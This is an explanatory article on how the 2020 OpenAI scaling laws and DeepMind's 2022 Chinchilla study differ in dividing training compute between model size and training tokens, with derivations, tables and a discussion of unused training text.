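# The Chinchilla revision of 2022 and the text that GPT-3-era language models left unused

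## What is traded when a training budget is split between model size and data?

The Chinchilla revision of 2022 changed how developers of large language models divide computing power between the size of a model and the amount of text they train it on. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that most of any extra computing power should go into a larger model and little into more text. OpenAI built GPT-3 along those lines a few months later. Other laboratories then built mostly larger models, but few trained them on more text than OpenAI had used. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) then found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's previous one but was trained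 on more than four times as much text, and it did better on nearly every test. If they were right, GPT-3 and its successors were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces every token with a whole number from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's vocabulary had 50,257 entries, and the one for Gopher, the large model DeepMind built before Chinchilla, had 32,000. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) explains that the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the model's whole task is to predict the next token. The right answer is the token that follows in the document, so nobody has to label the text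 and any piece of writing can serve as training material.

In English, a token is somewhat shorter than a word. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate about 0.8 words per token in *Will we run out of data?*. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used had 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. At those ratios, 300 billion tokens, a quantity that recurs throughout this history, is between 210 and 240 billion words.

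The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. A model that spread its probability evenly over OpenAI's whole vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Researchers average the loss over many tokens. Even for a perfect model, this average would stay above zero, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next token.

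The models discussed here are all transformers, neural networks that predict the next token by passing the preceding ones through a series of matrix multiplications. The entries of those matrices are the parameters, and their number, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3 has about 175 billion. Kaplan and colleagues estimate N for a transformer of standard proportions as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the network's width. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, this gives 173.9 billion. Another 0.6 billion or so parameters are embeddings, the tables that convert tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left these out of N. The omission hardly matters for GPT-3, but in a very small model the embeddings can outnumber all the other parameters.

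Training sets the parameters by repeated correction. For each batch of text, a forward pass computes the model's predictions and the loss. A backward pass then computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed a little, and the computer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, so training on 300 billion tokens took roughly 94,000 corrections.

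D is the number of tokens a model processes in training, counting repeats. An epoch is one full pass through a dataset, so two epochs over 150 billion tokens give the same D as one epoch over 300 billion, though the second run covers twice as much distinct text.

### Where C = 6ND comes from

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, also known as FLOPs. It can be estimated well from just the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass calculates how the loss depends on each layer's parameters, which is needed to update them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed for the calculation in the layer below. Each calculation takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward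 pass, so the backward pass takes 4N operations. (Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, points out that the bottom layer needs only the first calculation, but this saves little in a network of 96 layers.) The total is 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND for the whole run. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) still teach this rule at the University of Washington.

For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10^23 operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced the model, reported 3.14 × 10^23, using the unrounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about ten years to complete the training.

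The estimate omits some operations, chiefly those a transformer uses to compare each token with the earlier ones in its context. Brown and colleagues reckoned that these typically make up less than 10 percent of the total, and for GPT-3 the share is nearer 1 percent. For Gopher, the estimate is 5.0 × 10^23 operations, about an eighth below DeepMind's own count of 5.76 × 10^23. An error of that size is tolerable when the question is whether models should have been several times smaller.

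With C fixed, N and D trade against each other one for one, and doubling the model halves the tokens. GPT-3's budget would have paid equally well for any of these runs:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 350 billion | 150 billion | 0.4 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 87.5 billion | 600 billion | 6.9 |
| 43.75 billion | 1.2 trillion | 27 |

The ratio in the last column moves fast, since each halving of the model multiplies it by four.

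### The compute-optimal split

These runs use the same amount of compute but end at different losses. A very small model soon reaches the limit of what its parameters can capture, and further text then improves it very little. A very large model uses up the budget while its parameters are still far from their best values. The loss is lowest at some size in between, and a training run at that size is compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues write the problem as an equation whose solution is the model size N and amount of data D that give the lowest loss for a compute budget C, so the best pair depends on the budget.

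Laboratories care about this trade-off because they usually know beforehand how many chips they will have and for how long, and a full-scale run is too expensive to repeat with different model sizes. They therefore train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law that predicts loss from size, data or compute, and extrapolate to the large model. A mistake in the scaling law carries over to that model.

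"Compute-optimal" is narrower than "best". Both research groups assumed that a developer would always have enough text, and the term covers only the compute used in training. Running a finished model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so a company that expects heavy use has a reason to build a model smaller than the compute-optimal one and train it for longer.

The answers to the compute-optimal question are power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed exponent. Under the Kaplan rule of 2020, the best model size grows as about C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. The two exponents add up to one because C = 6ND. Ten times the compute then calls for a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as many tokens. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 puts both exponents at about 0.5, so the same increase in compute raises size and tokens 3.2-fold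 each.

The difference between the two rules looks small for a tenfold increase in compute, but it compounds. For a thousandfold increase, the Kaplan rule makes the model 155 times larger and uses 6.5 times as many tokens, while the Chinchilla rule increases both by a factor of 32. The exponents describe only how the best split shifts as budgets grow. Its starting point depends on a constant that researchers also have to fit to their experiments.

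### Text that exists, text collected, text used

Talk of "unused" text runs together three different quantities.

The text stock is all existing text that could be collected for training. Villalobos and colleagues estimated it for 2024 by multiplying the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of plain text on a page and converting the result to tokens. Their median for the indexed web is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages and the usual starting point for training sets, holds about 130 trillion by their estimate. These raw totals include duplicates and low-quality text. They judge that only 10 to 40 percent of web text, after duplicates are removed, is good enough to train on without significantly harming the model. The web was smaller in 2020, though probably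 not by much. They allow for growth of at most 10 percent a year, which would put the 2020 stock at more than two thirds of the 2024 figure.

A laboratory's dataset is the part of the stock of text that it has downloaded, filtered and stripped of duplicates. For GPT-3, OpenAI took 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019 and kept the pages that most resembled a set of high-quality reference texts, which cut 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. With two collections of books, Wikipedia and a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, the dataset came to 499 billion tokens. This size was partly a choice. Brown and colleagues note that Common Crawl, at nearly a trillion words, was big enough to train their largest models without repeating any text, so OpenAI could filter it strictly.

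OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, drawn from the 499 billion it had cleaned and stored. It sampled more heavily from the sources it rated highly, so the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of the Common Crawl text. Without the repeats, GPT-3 saw roughly 240 billion distinct tokens, about half of what OpenAI had stored. DeepMind used an even smaller share of its text. Rae and colleagues trained Gopher on 300 billion of the about 2.35 trillion tokens in its dataset, MassiveText, or 12.8 percent.

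A laboratory could have used more of the text already on its disks just by splitting the same compute differently between model size and data. To use text that was still on the web, it would first have had to crawl, filter and store it.

### Data headroom and overhang

Data headroom is the number of additional tokens that a laboratory could have obtained and that would have made its model better for the same training budget. If a laboratory trains on 300 billion tokens when a trillion would have been best for its budget, but could have gathered only 800 billion, the headroom is 500 billion tokens, even if the web contains far more. At fixed compute, training on these extra tokens also means building a smaller model.

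Overhang is an older, looser term that was first applied to hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a forecasting group, describes a case where enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time someone writes the software. Two months after GPT-3 appeared, Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, used the word for an ability that people have had for quite some time without realizing it, and that produces surprising results once somebody notices. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* doesn't require that the ability go unnoticed, only that leading laboratories could raise their systems' capabilities quickly if they wanted to and were allowed to. Jones's sense best fits text left unused because of a mistaken scaling law, since the text has built up and could produce a rapid gain once someone learns how to use it.

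In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a machine of human-level intelligence might improve very fast by reading what civilization has already written. A participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 6* objected that such a machine would surely have gone through most of the internet on its way to human level, and doubted that such an easy source of improvement would still be "sitting untouched". The same objection applies to any claimed overhang of unused resources, so anyone who claims one has to explain why capable people with strong incentives to use the resource left it alone.

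Headroom is an overhang only if it allows a sudden gain. There would have been no such gain if the extra text had lowered the loss only slightly or had taken years to gather.

### From January 2020 to March 2022

The two results came twenty-six months apart. Between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, the largest models grew but their training text did not. Jurassic-1, from AI21 Labs, had 178 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

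| Date | Event | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish OpenAI's scaling laws | up to 1.5 billion in the experiments | datasets of up to 23 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| December 2021 | DeepMind presents Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| March 2022 | Hoffmann and colleagues present Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |

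## Why did the 2020 scaling laws say that data could grow slowly?

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed less text to reach any given loss. They reasoned that because a bigger model learns more from each token, it needs only a little more text than its predecessor. The exponents in their rule came from formulas they fitted to many small training runs.

### The experiments

The models used to derive the 2020 scaling laws ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. At a fixed number of parameters, varying the ratio of width to depth fortyfold changed the loss by only a few percent, so the laws could describe a model by its parameter count, N, alone.

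The training text was WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The researchers kept 0.66 billion of its 22.9 billion tokens for testing. By default, a run took 250,000 steps, each on a batch of 524,288 tokens (512 sequences of 1,024). That is about 131 billion tokens per run, or nearly six passes over the corpus.

By default, all models also used the same learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the updates over a run. The rate rose for 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. The researchers estimated what a shorter run would achieve from the loss partway through a long one, a shortcut that Hoffmann and colleagues later criticized. In separate experiments, the researchers trained on subsets of the corpus, the smallest with 22 million tokens.

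### What limits the loss

Two of the fitted laws describe a model that is short of only one thing. When text is plentiful and training continues until it hardly helps any more, the loss depends on the number of parameters:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

When the dataset is the limit, the loss depends on its size:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

In this second law, D is the number of distinct tokens in the dataset rather than the number of tokens processed. The researchers measured the law by training a model of about 700 million parameters on each subset until the loss on the test text stopped falling.

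Both exponents are small, so doubling the model lowers the loss by 5 percent and doubling the dataset lowers it by 6 percent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters and enough text to train them.

A third law concerns training time. With unlimited text, the loss of a model with N parameters after S steps is

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss that the model would reach if training went on forever, and the second is the extra loss that more training can still remove. The exponent in the second term is ten times as large, so that term shrinks much faster. It is 0.31 nats after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000, whatever the size of the model. For the largest model in the experiments, the first term is about 2.3 nats, which further training cannot reduce. On these figures, more steps soon stop being worth the compute,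 and only a larger model can lower the loss much further.

Steps are not tokens, however, because a step can use a small batch or a large one. S in the formula counts steps with very large batches. The researchers therefore needed a rule for batch size, and took one from earlier work at OpenAI. Up to a certain critical batch size, putting more text into each batch cuts the number of steps almost in proportion. Beyond it, the extra text is increasingly wasted. They found that the critical size depends on the loss the model has reached, and on the model's size only through that loss:

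B = 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens

The critical batch size doubles with every 13 percent drop in the loss, and for the largest models in the 2020 paper it was one to two million tokens by the end of training. Training at this size is a compromise between time and compute, taking twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum compute. The same factor of two appears when the 2020 scaling rule is applied to GPT-3.

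### From the laws to the split

Training compute is 6 × N × B × S, where N is the model size, B is the batch size and S is the number of steps. For a fixed budget, the number of steps therefore follows from the model size and the batch size. Kaplan and colleagues substituted this into their law for training time, which adds a loss term for model size to one for steps, and looked for the N that gives the lowest loss. At that N, the steps term is always about a tenth of the model-size term, so a larger budget has to shrink both by the same percentage. Loss falls much more slowly with model size than with steps, so model size needs far more of the added compute.

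Suppose a developer wants to lower the loss by a tenth. The exponents require a model 4 times as large but only 1.15 times as many steps. The critical batch size rises 1.65-fold, so the run processes 1.9 times as many tokens. The run therefore needs 7.6 times as much compute, and most of the increase comes from the larger model.

These formulas imply that the best model size grows as about C^0.7, where C is the compute budget. The researchers also read the best size directly from their training curves, which gave C^0.73, the exponent in the Kaplan rule. Batch size grew as C^0.24 and the number of steps as C^0.03, an exponent so small that they could not rule out zero. The number of training tokens is batch size times steps, so it grew as C^0.27.

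When compute increases a billionfold, the model becomes 3.7 million times larger and the batches about 145 times larger, while the number of steps less than doubles. This was attractive in practice because steps have to run one after another, but more chips can process a larger batch in parallel. A laboratory with enough hardware could therefore train bigger models without taking much longer.

The best split of compute keeps the error from limited data in balance with the error from limited model size. In the 2020 laws, the data exponent (0.095) is larger than the model exponent (0.076), so adding data reduces the loss faster than adding parameters. Data therefore needs less extra compute to keep up, and more can go into the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule that data could grow slowly can look as if it contradicts the laws behind it. The 0.095 also describes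 repeated training on a limited dataset and was not used to derive the split, which came from the exponents for model size, steps and batch size.

### Large models, stopped early

One piece of practical advice from the 2020 scaling laws was to prefer large models because they learn more per token. The smallest models needed almost 100 times as much text as a very large one to reach the same loss.

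Kaplan and colleagues also recommended stopping training early, when the loss is still about 10 percent above the level the model would eventually reach. They compared this with what they took to be normal practice, training to within 2 percent of that level. To reach the same loss, the compute-efficient run uses a model 2.7 times as large, about an eighth as many updates, and 65 percent less compute. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

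Hoffmann and colleagues agreed that training a large model to its lowest possible loss is wasteful, but they disagreed about how early to stop. The answer depends on the exponents, and the 2020 evidence for those was weaker than the smooth curves made it appear. Training the largest model in the 2020 experiments for the default length took about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, and training GPT-3 took about 270 times as many. Over that range, an error of 0.1 in the exponent relating model size to compute changes the recommended model size by a factor of 1.75.

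"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged some weaknesses. The researchers had no theory to explain the laws, and they were "not especially confident" about the critical batch size far outside the range they had tested. They also noted that a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite, that data had to grow faster than the model.

### The rule at GPT-3's budget

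The Kaplan rule also gives absolute numbers. It puts the best model size at 1.3 billion parameters times C_min^0.73, where C_min is the least compute that could reach the same loss, measured in petaflop-days. A run at the critical batch size uses twice that much. One petaflop-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days, so C_min is 1,820. The formula then gives 311 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for 168 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, a little over half that size, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, almost twice as much text.

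The result depends on which version of the rule one uses. Another formula in the paper, for the number of tokens, has a constant twice as large as the one in the summary. It gives about 280 billion tokens and 186 billion parameters, which is almost exactly GPT-3. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's follow-up in October of that year, restated the rule without halving the compute. Taken literally, that version gives about 515 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The summary's version is probably the standard one, since at 10^21 operations it gives 4.68 billion parameters, the same figure that Hoffmann and colleagues attribute to the Kaplan rule. None of the three versions gives more than 300 billion tokens.

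By the standard reading, OpenAI's departure from the rule required little extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated the penalty for choosing the wrong size, which comes to a little over 20 percent more compute for a model 0.56 times the optimum. They mentioned that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than is efficient, which may partly explain OpenAI's choice. OpenAI may also have wanted to train every version of GPT-3 on the same amount of data, since Brown and colleagues trained eight versions, from 125 million parameters up, on 300 billion tokens each.

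The scaling laws did influence GPT-3. Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan and McCandlish with using them to guide decisions about model and data size, and write that, based on that analysis, they trained much larger models on "many fewer tokens than is typical". They compare the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model with 355 million parameters that had processed 2 trillion tokens. The GPT-3 version took about the same compute, with over seven times the parameters and less than a sixth of the tokens. Google's T5 models had processed a trillion tokens each, though BERT, also from Google, had processed only 250 billion.

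### A contradiction inside the paper

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their results could not all hold at very large scale. The trouble starts with overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training text so closely that it does worse on new text. From the runs on small subsets, they estimated how many distinct tokens a model needs to avoid this:

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

A model eight times as large needs about five times as much text. The formula gives 23 billion tokens, about the size of WebText2, for a model with a billion parameters, and roughly a trillion tokens for one with 175 billion.

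Under the Kaplan rule, model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73. The text needed to avoid overfitting grows as N^0.74, or C^0.54, but the text processed in a compute-efficient run grows only as C^0.26 (C^0.27 in the paper's summary). At some compute budget, the text processed must therefore fall below the amount needed. The model would then overfit on its first pass through the text, which makes little sense because all the text is new to it.

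The conflict also appears in the predicted losses. According to the law for limited data, no model trained on D tokens should reach a loss below L(D). If text grows as slowly as the rule allows, this floor falls as about C^-0.03. The loss predicted for compute-efficient training falls faster, as C^-0.05, so it must eventually drop below the floor. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, with a loss of 1.7 nats, but warned that these values could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. With the constants in their summary, the two curves cross at a similar compute budget but at only about 250 billion tokens.

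At the time of the experiments, this crossing point was far away. GPT-3 came much closer a few months later, with a C_min within a factor of six of the crossing. Given the stated uncertainty, GPT-3 may already have passed it.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" says the most obvious explanation is that the scaling laws break down at or before the crossing. It also offers a bolder conjecture, that a model at the crossing has extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss there, 1.7 nats, would then be a rough estimate of the randomness in language itself.

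Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in models of small images and proposed a different explanation. Small models use data inefficiently and don't learn all they could from it in one pass. Larger models waste less, so part of the improvement with size comes from learning more of what the data can teach. Once models learn all they can in one pass, progress has to slow down, and the best balance between model and data "may eventually change", which hinted that data would have to grow faster. Yet the same paper repeated the advice that data should grow much more slowly than the model, as about N^0.4, and argued that even large errors would not overturn this. To support the advice, it reported exponents for model size between 0.64 and 0.75 for images, video, mathematics problems and mixtures of images and text. Its exponent for language, 0.73, was taken from the first paper and not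 measured again.

OpenAI had not already found the Chinchilla rule, in which tokens grow as about C^0.5, even though its figure of 0.54 is close. The exponents of 0.73 for the model and 0.54 for the data add up to 1.27, so a single pass over that much text would take more compute than the budget allows. If one keeps the condition D ∝ N^0.74 and makes the exponents add up to one, the model grows as C^0.57 and the data as C^0.43. This is nearer to an equal split than the Kaplan rule. However, the condition describes how much distinct text is needed to prevent overfitting when a model trains almost to convergence, and Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that such training is not usually the most efficient use of compute.

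### How 300 billion tokens became customary

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the nearly constant token counts of GPT-3's successors to the scaling laws and to the example of GPT-3 itself. The last two columns of this table show what the standard reading of the Kaplan rule gives for the same budgets, with compute estimated as 6ND:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameters under the Kaplan rule | Tokens under the Kaplan rule |
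|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 311 billion | 168 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 316 billion | 169 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 440 billion | 191 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 649 billion | 221 billion |

All four models were smaller than the rule recommended, and all four processed more text. The laboratories did not follow the rule exactly, but they did act on its general conclusion that data matters less than size. Rae and colleagues trained every model in the Gopher family on 300 billion tokens, even the smallest, which had 44 million parameters. That model saw almost 7,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher itself.

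LaMDA, Google's dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, was an exception, but sources disagree on whether it was trained on more text than usual or less. Hoffmann and colleagues list it with 168 billion tokens, which would make it the model with the least text. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports 3 million training steps of 256,000 tokens each, or about 768 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 674 billion. The developers' account deserves more weight, and by either of the higher figures LaMDA processed more than twice the customary amount. Its ratio of around five tokens per parameter was about three times GPT-3's.

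GPT-3's results gave other laboratories little reason to question the custom. Brown and colleagues found that the loss kept falling with compute along nearly the same power law for another two orders of magnitude, which supported the forecast that larger runs would do better. The results did not test the split between model and data, because every model in the series was trained on the same number of tokens. The rule also gave no reason to expect a shortage of text. By the standard reading, a developer would need 300 billion tokens only when training a model of 1.5 trillion parameters with about 8.5 times GPT-3's compute.

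## How did the Chinchilla study reach a different answer in 2022?

Like Kaplan and colleagues two years earlier, Hoffmann and colleagues asked which model size and how much text give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of the models behind the 2020 laws had fewer than 100 million.

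The team trained each model size for several lengths of time and matched the learning-rate schedule to each run, so that the rate reached its lowest point just as the run ended. The 2020 experiments had used one schedule for almost every run. In a side experiment, the team tried cosine schedules between 1 and 5 times as long as the run, and the final loss was clearly worse once the schedule was more than 25 percent too long. Because the 2022 runs covered less than one epoch, nearly every batch was new to the model, and the researchers could use the smoothed training loss as an estimate of the loss on unseen text.

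The Chinchilla study then estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways: from the lower envelope of the training curves, from isoFLOP curves, and from a formula for the loss.

### The lower envelope

For each model size from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues trained four models, with the longest schedule 16 times the length of the shortest. They plotted all the training curves together, showing how each model's loss fell as training used more compute. At any given amount of compute, the model with the lowest loss has the best size for that budget, at least among the sizes tried, and the text it has processed by that point is the best amount of data. These lowest points form the lower envelope of the curves.

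The researchers read off the best model size and token count at 1,500 budgets, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They then fitted one power law to the sizes and another to the token counts, and both exponents were 0.50. Extended to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the power laws give 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

Midway through a run, the learning rate has not yet come down, so the loss is higher than the model could have reached with the same compute. This could have made the method unreliable, but every point on the envelope came from the last 15 percent of its run, when training was nearly finished.

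### IsoFLOP curves

For the isoFLOP curves, the researchers set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and varied the model size within each budget. On the same budget, a larger model processed fewer tokens.

For each compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues plotted final loss against model size, fitted a parabola to the results, and took its lowest point as the best size. A power law through the nine lowest points gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. At Gopher's budget, this comes to 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The method uses far fewer data points than the envelope, but Hoffmann and colleagues note that each represents a fully trained model. When they repeated the fit on random samples of the data, the middle 80 percent of the estimates for the size exponent lay between 0.46 and 0.53, well below the 0.73 in the Kaplan rule.

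Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have since used the isoFLOP method, probably because it needs only simple curve fitting. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a flaw in the method. The valley is not exactly a parabola, and if the loss rises more steeply on one side than on the other, the fitted minimum shifts. For a valley with the shape that Hoffmann and colleagues published, this shift makes the number of tokens wrong by 0.3 percent when the models tried range from half to twice the best size, and by 5 percent when they range from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it.

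An error of that kind is the same at every budget, so it does not change the exponents. The error is more serious when the model sizes tested are not centered on the best one and the offset varies with the budget, because this changes the exponents too. Czech and colleagues see signs of this problem in the published Chinchilla curves. Using Chinchilla data, they estimate that the parabola method would waste 38 percent of the compute at Gopher's budget compared with the split from a direct fit of the loss formula. Removing off-center and nearly flat data cuts this to 12.5 percent. The isoFLOP estimate of 63 billion parameters is therefore less precise than it looks from the smooth curves.

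### A formula for the loss

The last method fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly random. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens, when the model has made a limited number of corrections on a limited sample of text. In the formula, the second and third terms are independent, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one.

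Hoffmann and colleagues searched for the five constants that best matched the logarithms of the observed losses. They measured the mismatch with the Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight than the usual squared error does. A search like this can settle on a poor solution, so they started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations and kept the best result:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

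Later researchers have revised these constants, but the form of the equation is still standard. Both fitted exponents are well below one half, the rough theoretical benchmark, so both shortfalls shrink slowly.

According to the formula, Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. It had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so its limited size added 0.05 nats to its loss and its limited data added 0.25. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, those figures are 0.08 and 0.16, which makes its loss about 0.06 nats lower. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of about 1.94 nats, almost the same as the 70-billion-parameter model's.

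### Deriving the best split

For a fixed budget C, the number of tokens is D = C / 6N. Substituting this into the formula leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero. This gives the condition

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

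The left side is proportional to the drop in loss from one percent more parameters, and the right side to the drop from one percent more text. At the best split, the two are equal. For Gopher, the right side is about four times the left, so one percent more text would have reduced the loss about four times as much as one percent more parameters.

Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives the best size and the best number of tokens:

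N = G × (C / 6)^a, with a = β / (α + β)

D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^b, with b = α / (α + β)

G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β))

The exponent for model size has β, the data exponent, in its numerator because the input whose shortfall shrinks more slowly has to grow faster to keep up. Here the data shortfall shrinks slightly more slowly, so the amount of text has to grow slightly faster than the model. In the 2020 law for training time, the two exponents differed tenfold, so most of the growth went into the model.

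With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a is 0.45 and b is 0.55. Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.46 and 0.54. They also report a best model size of 40 billion parameters at Gopher's compute budget, while the published constants give 32 billion. Rounding can explain most of this gap, since a β of 0.284, which also rounds to 0.28, gives 38 billion.

Forty billion parameters is still well below the estimates from the other two methods. The formula fits the small runs less well than the large ones, and the Huber loss treats many of the small runs as outliers. The large runs therefore dominate the fit, and they imply a smaller model than an extrapolation from the small runs would.

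### Twenty tokens per parameter

If both exponents are 0.5, the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. With the envelope method, the ratio is about 20 for a model with 400 million parameters and 21 for one with a trillion, so the Chinchilla rule is often shortened to 20 tokens per parameter. Setting D = 20N in C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model size is N = √(C/120), or 69 billion parameters at Gopher's budget.

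| Method | Exponents (parameters, tokens) | Best split at Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters | Tokens per parameter at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope | 0.50, 0.50 | 67 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens | 20 | 21 |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49, 0.51 | 63 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 | 27 |
| Loss formula | 0.46, 0.54 | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 27 | 94 |

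The shorthand leaves out a disagreement between the methods. Under the loss formula, the ratio should rise steadily with the budget, and a trillion-parameter model needs more than four times as much text as it does under the envelope method. But all three methods put the best model for Gopher's budget at a quarter of Gopher's size or less.

The rule also makes very large models hard to justify. By the envelope method, a trillion-parameter model is the best choice only for a developer with about 220 times Gopher's compute and 21 trillion training tokens.

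DeepMind soon applied the rule to PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google released in April 2022. PaLM was trained on 768 billion tokens, using about five times Chinchilla's compute, and it beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a summary on DeepMind's website, said that DeepMind's methods predicted this result given the larger compute budget, but that a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens would have used that budget better. The published formula is consistent with both claims, giving a loss of 1.94 nats for Chinchilla, 1.92 for a model like PaLM and 1.89 for the recommended model.

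### Checks on small runs

MassiveText, the dataset behind these runs, mixes web pages, books, news and code, and the best split between parameters and tokens might depend on the mixture. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore repeated the isoFLOP analysis, with four budgets up to 10^21 operations, on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on computer code from GitHub. Both exponents were 0.50 for C4, while for code they were 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for tokens. At Gopher's budget, the C4 fit gives 73 billion parameters and the code fit gives 59 billion. This agreement between very different kinds of text is some evidence that the split doesn't depend heavily on the mixture, although both collections are also parts of MassiveText and the team used the same tokenizer throughout.

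They also tested the two rules against each other at a budget of 10^21 operations, for which the Kaplan rule recommends 4.68 billion parameters and the envelope method 2.86 billion. The researchers trained one model of 4.74 billion parameters and another of 2.80 billion, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The budget allowed about 35 billion tokens for the larger model and about 60 billion for the smaller one. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

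This is the cleanest comparison in the study, because little besides the split differed. But the loss formula puts the smaller model's advantage at only about 0.02 nats, because the two rules still give fairly similar splits at this compute budget, which is 1/576 of Gopher's.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

For the large test, the researchers used Gopher's compute budget to train a model of the size they estimated was best for that budget. Their estimates ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and they chose 70 billion, citing the dataset and computational efficiency. The resulting model, Chinchilla, has the same 80 layers as Gopher but is half as wide, so it has a quarter of the parameters.

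By the 6ND estimate, training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens took 17 percent more compute than training Gopher. (The summary on DeepMind's website gives 1.3 trillion tokens, which would halve the difference.) According to the loss formula, 17 percent more compute lowers the loss by less than 0.01 nats, so the difference hardly affects the result.

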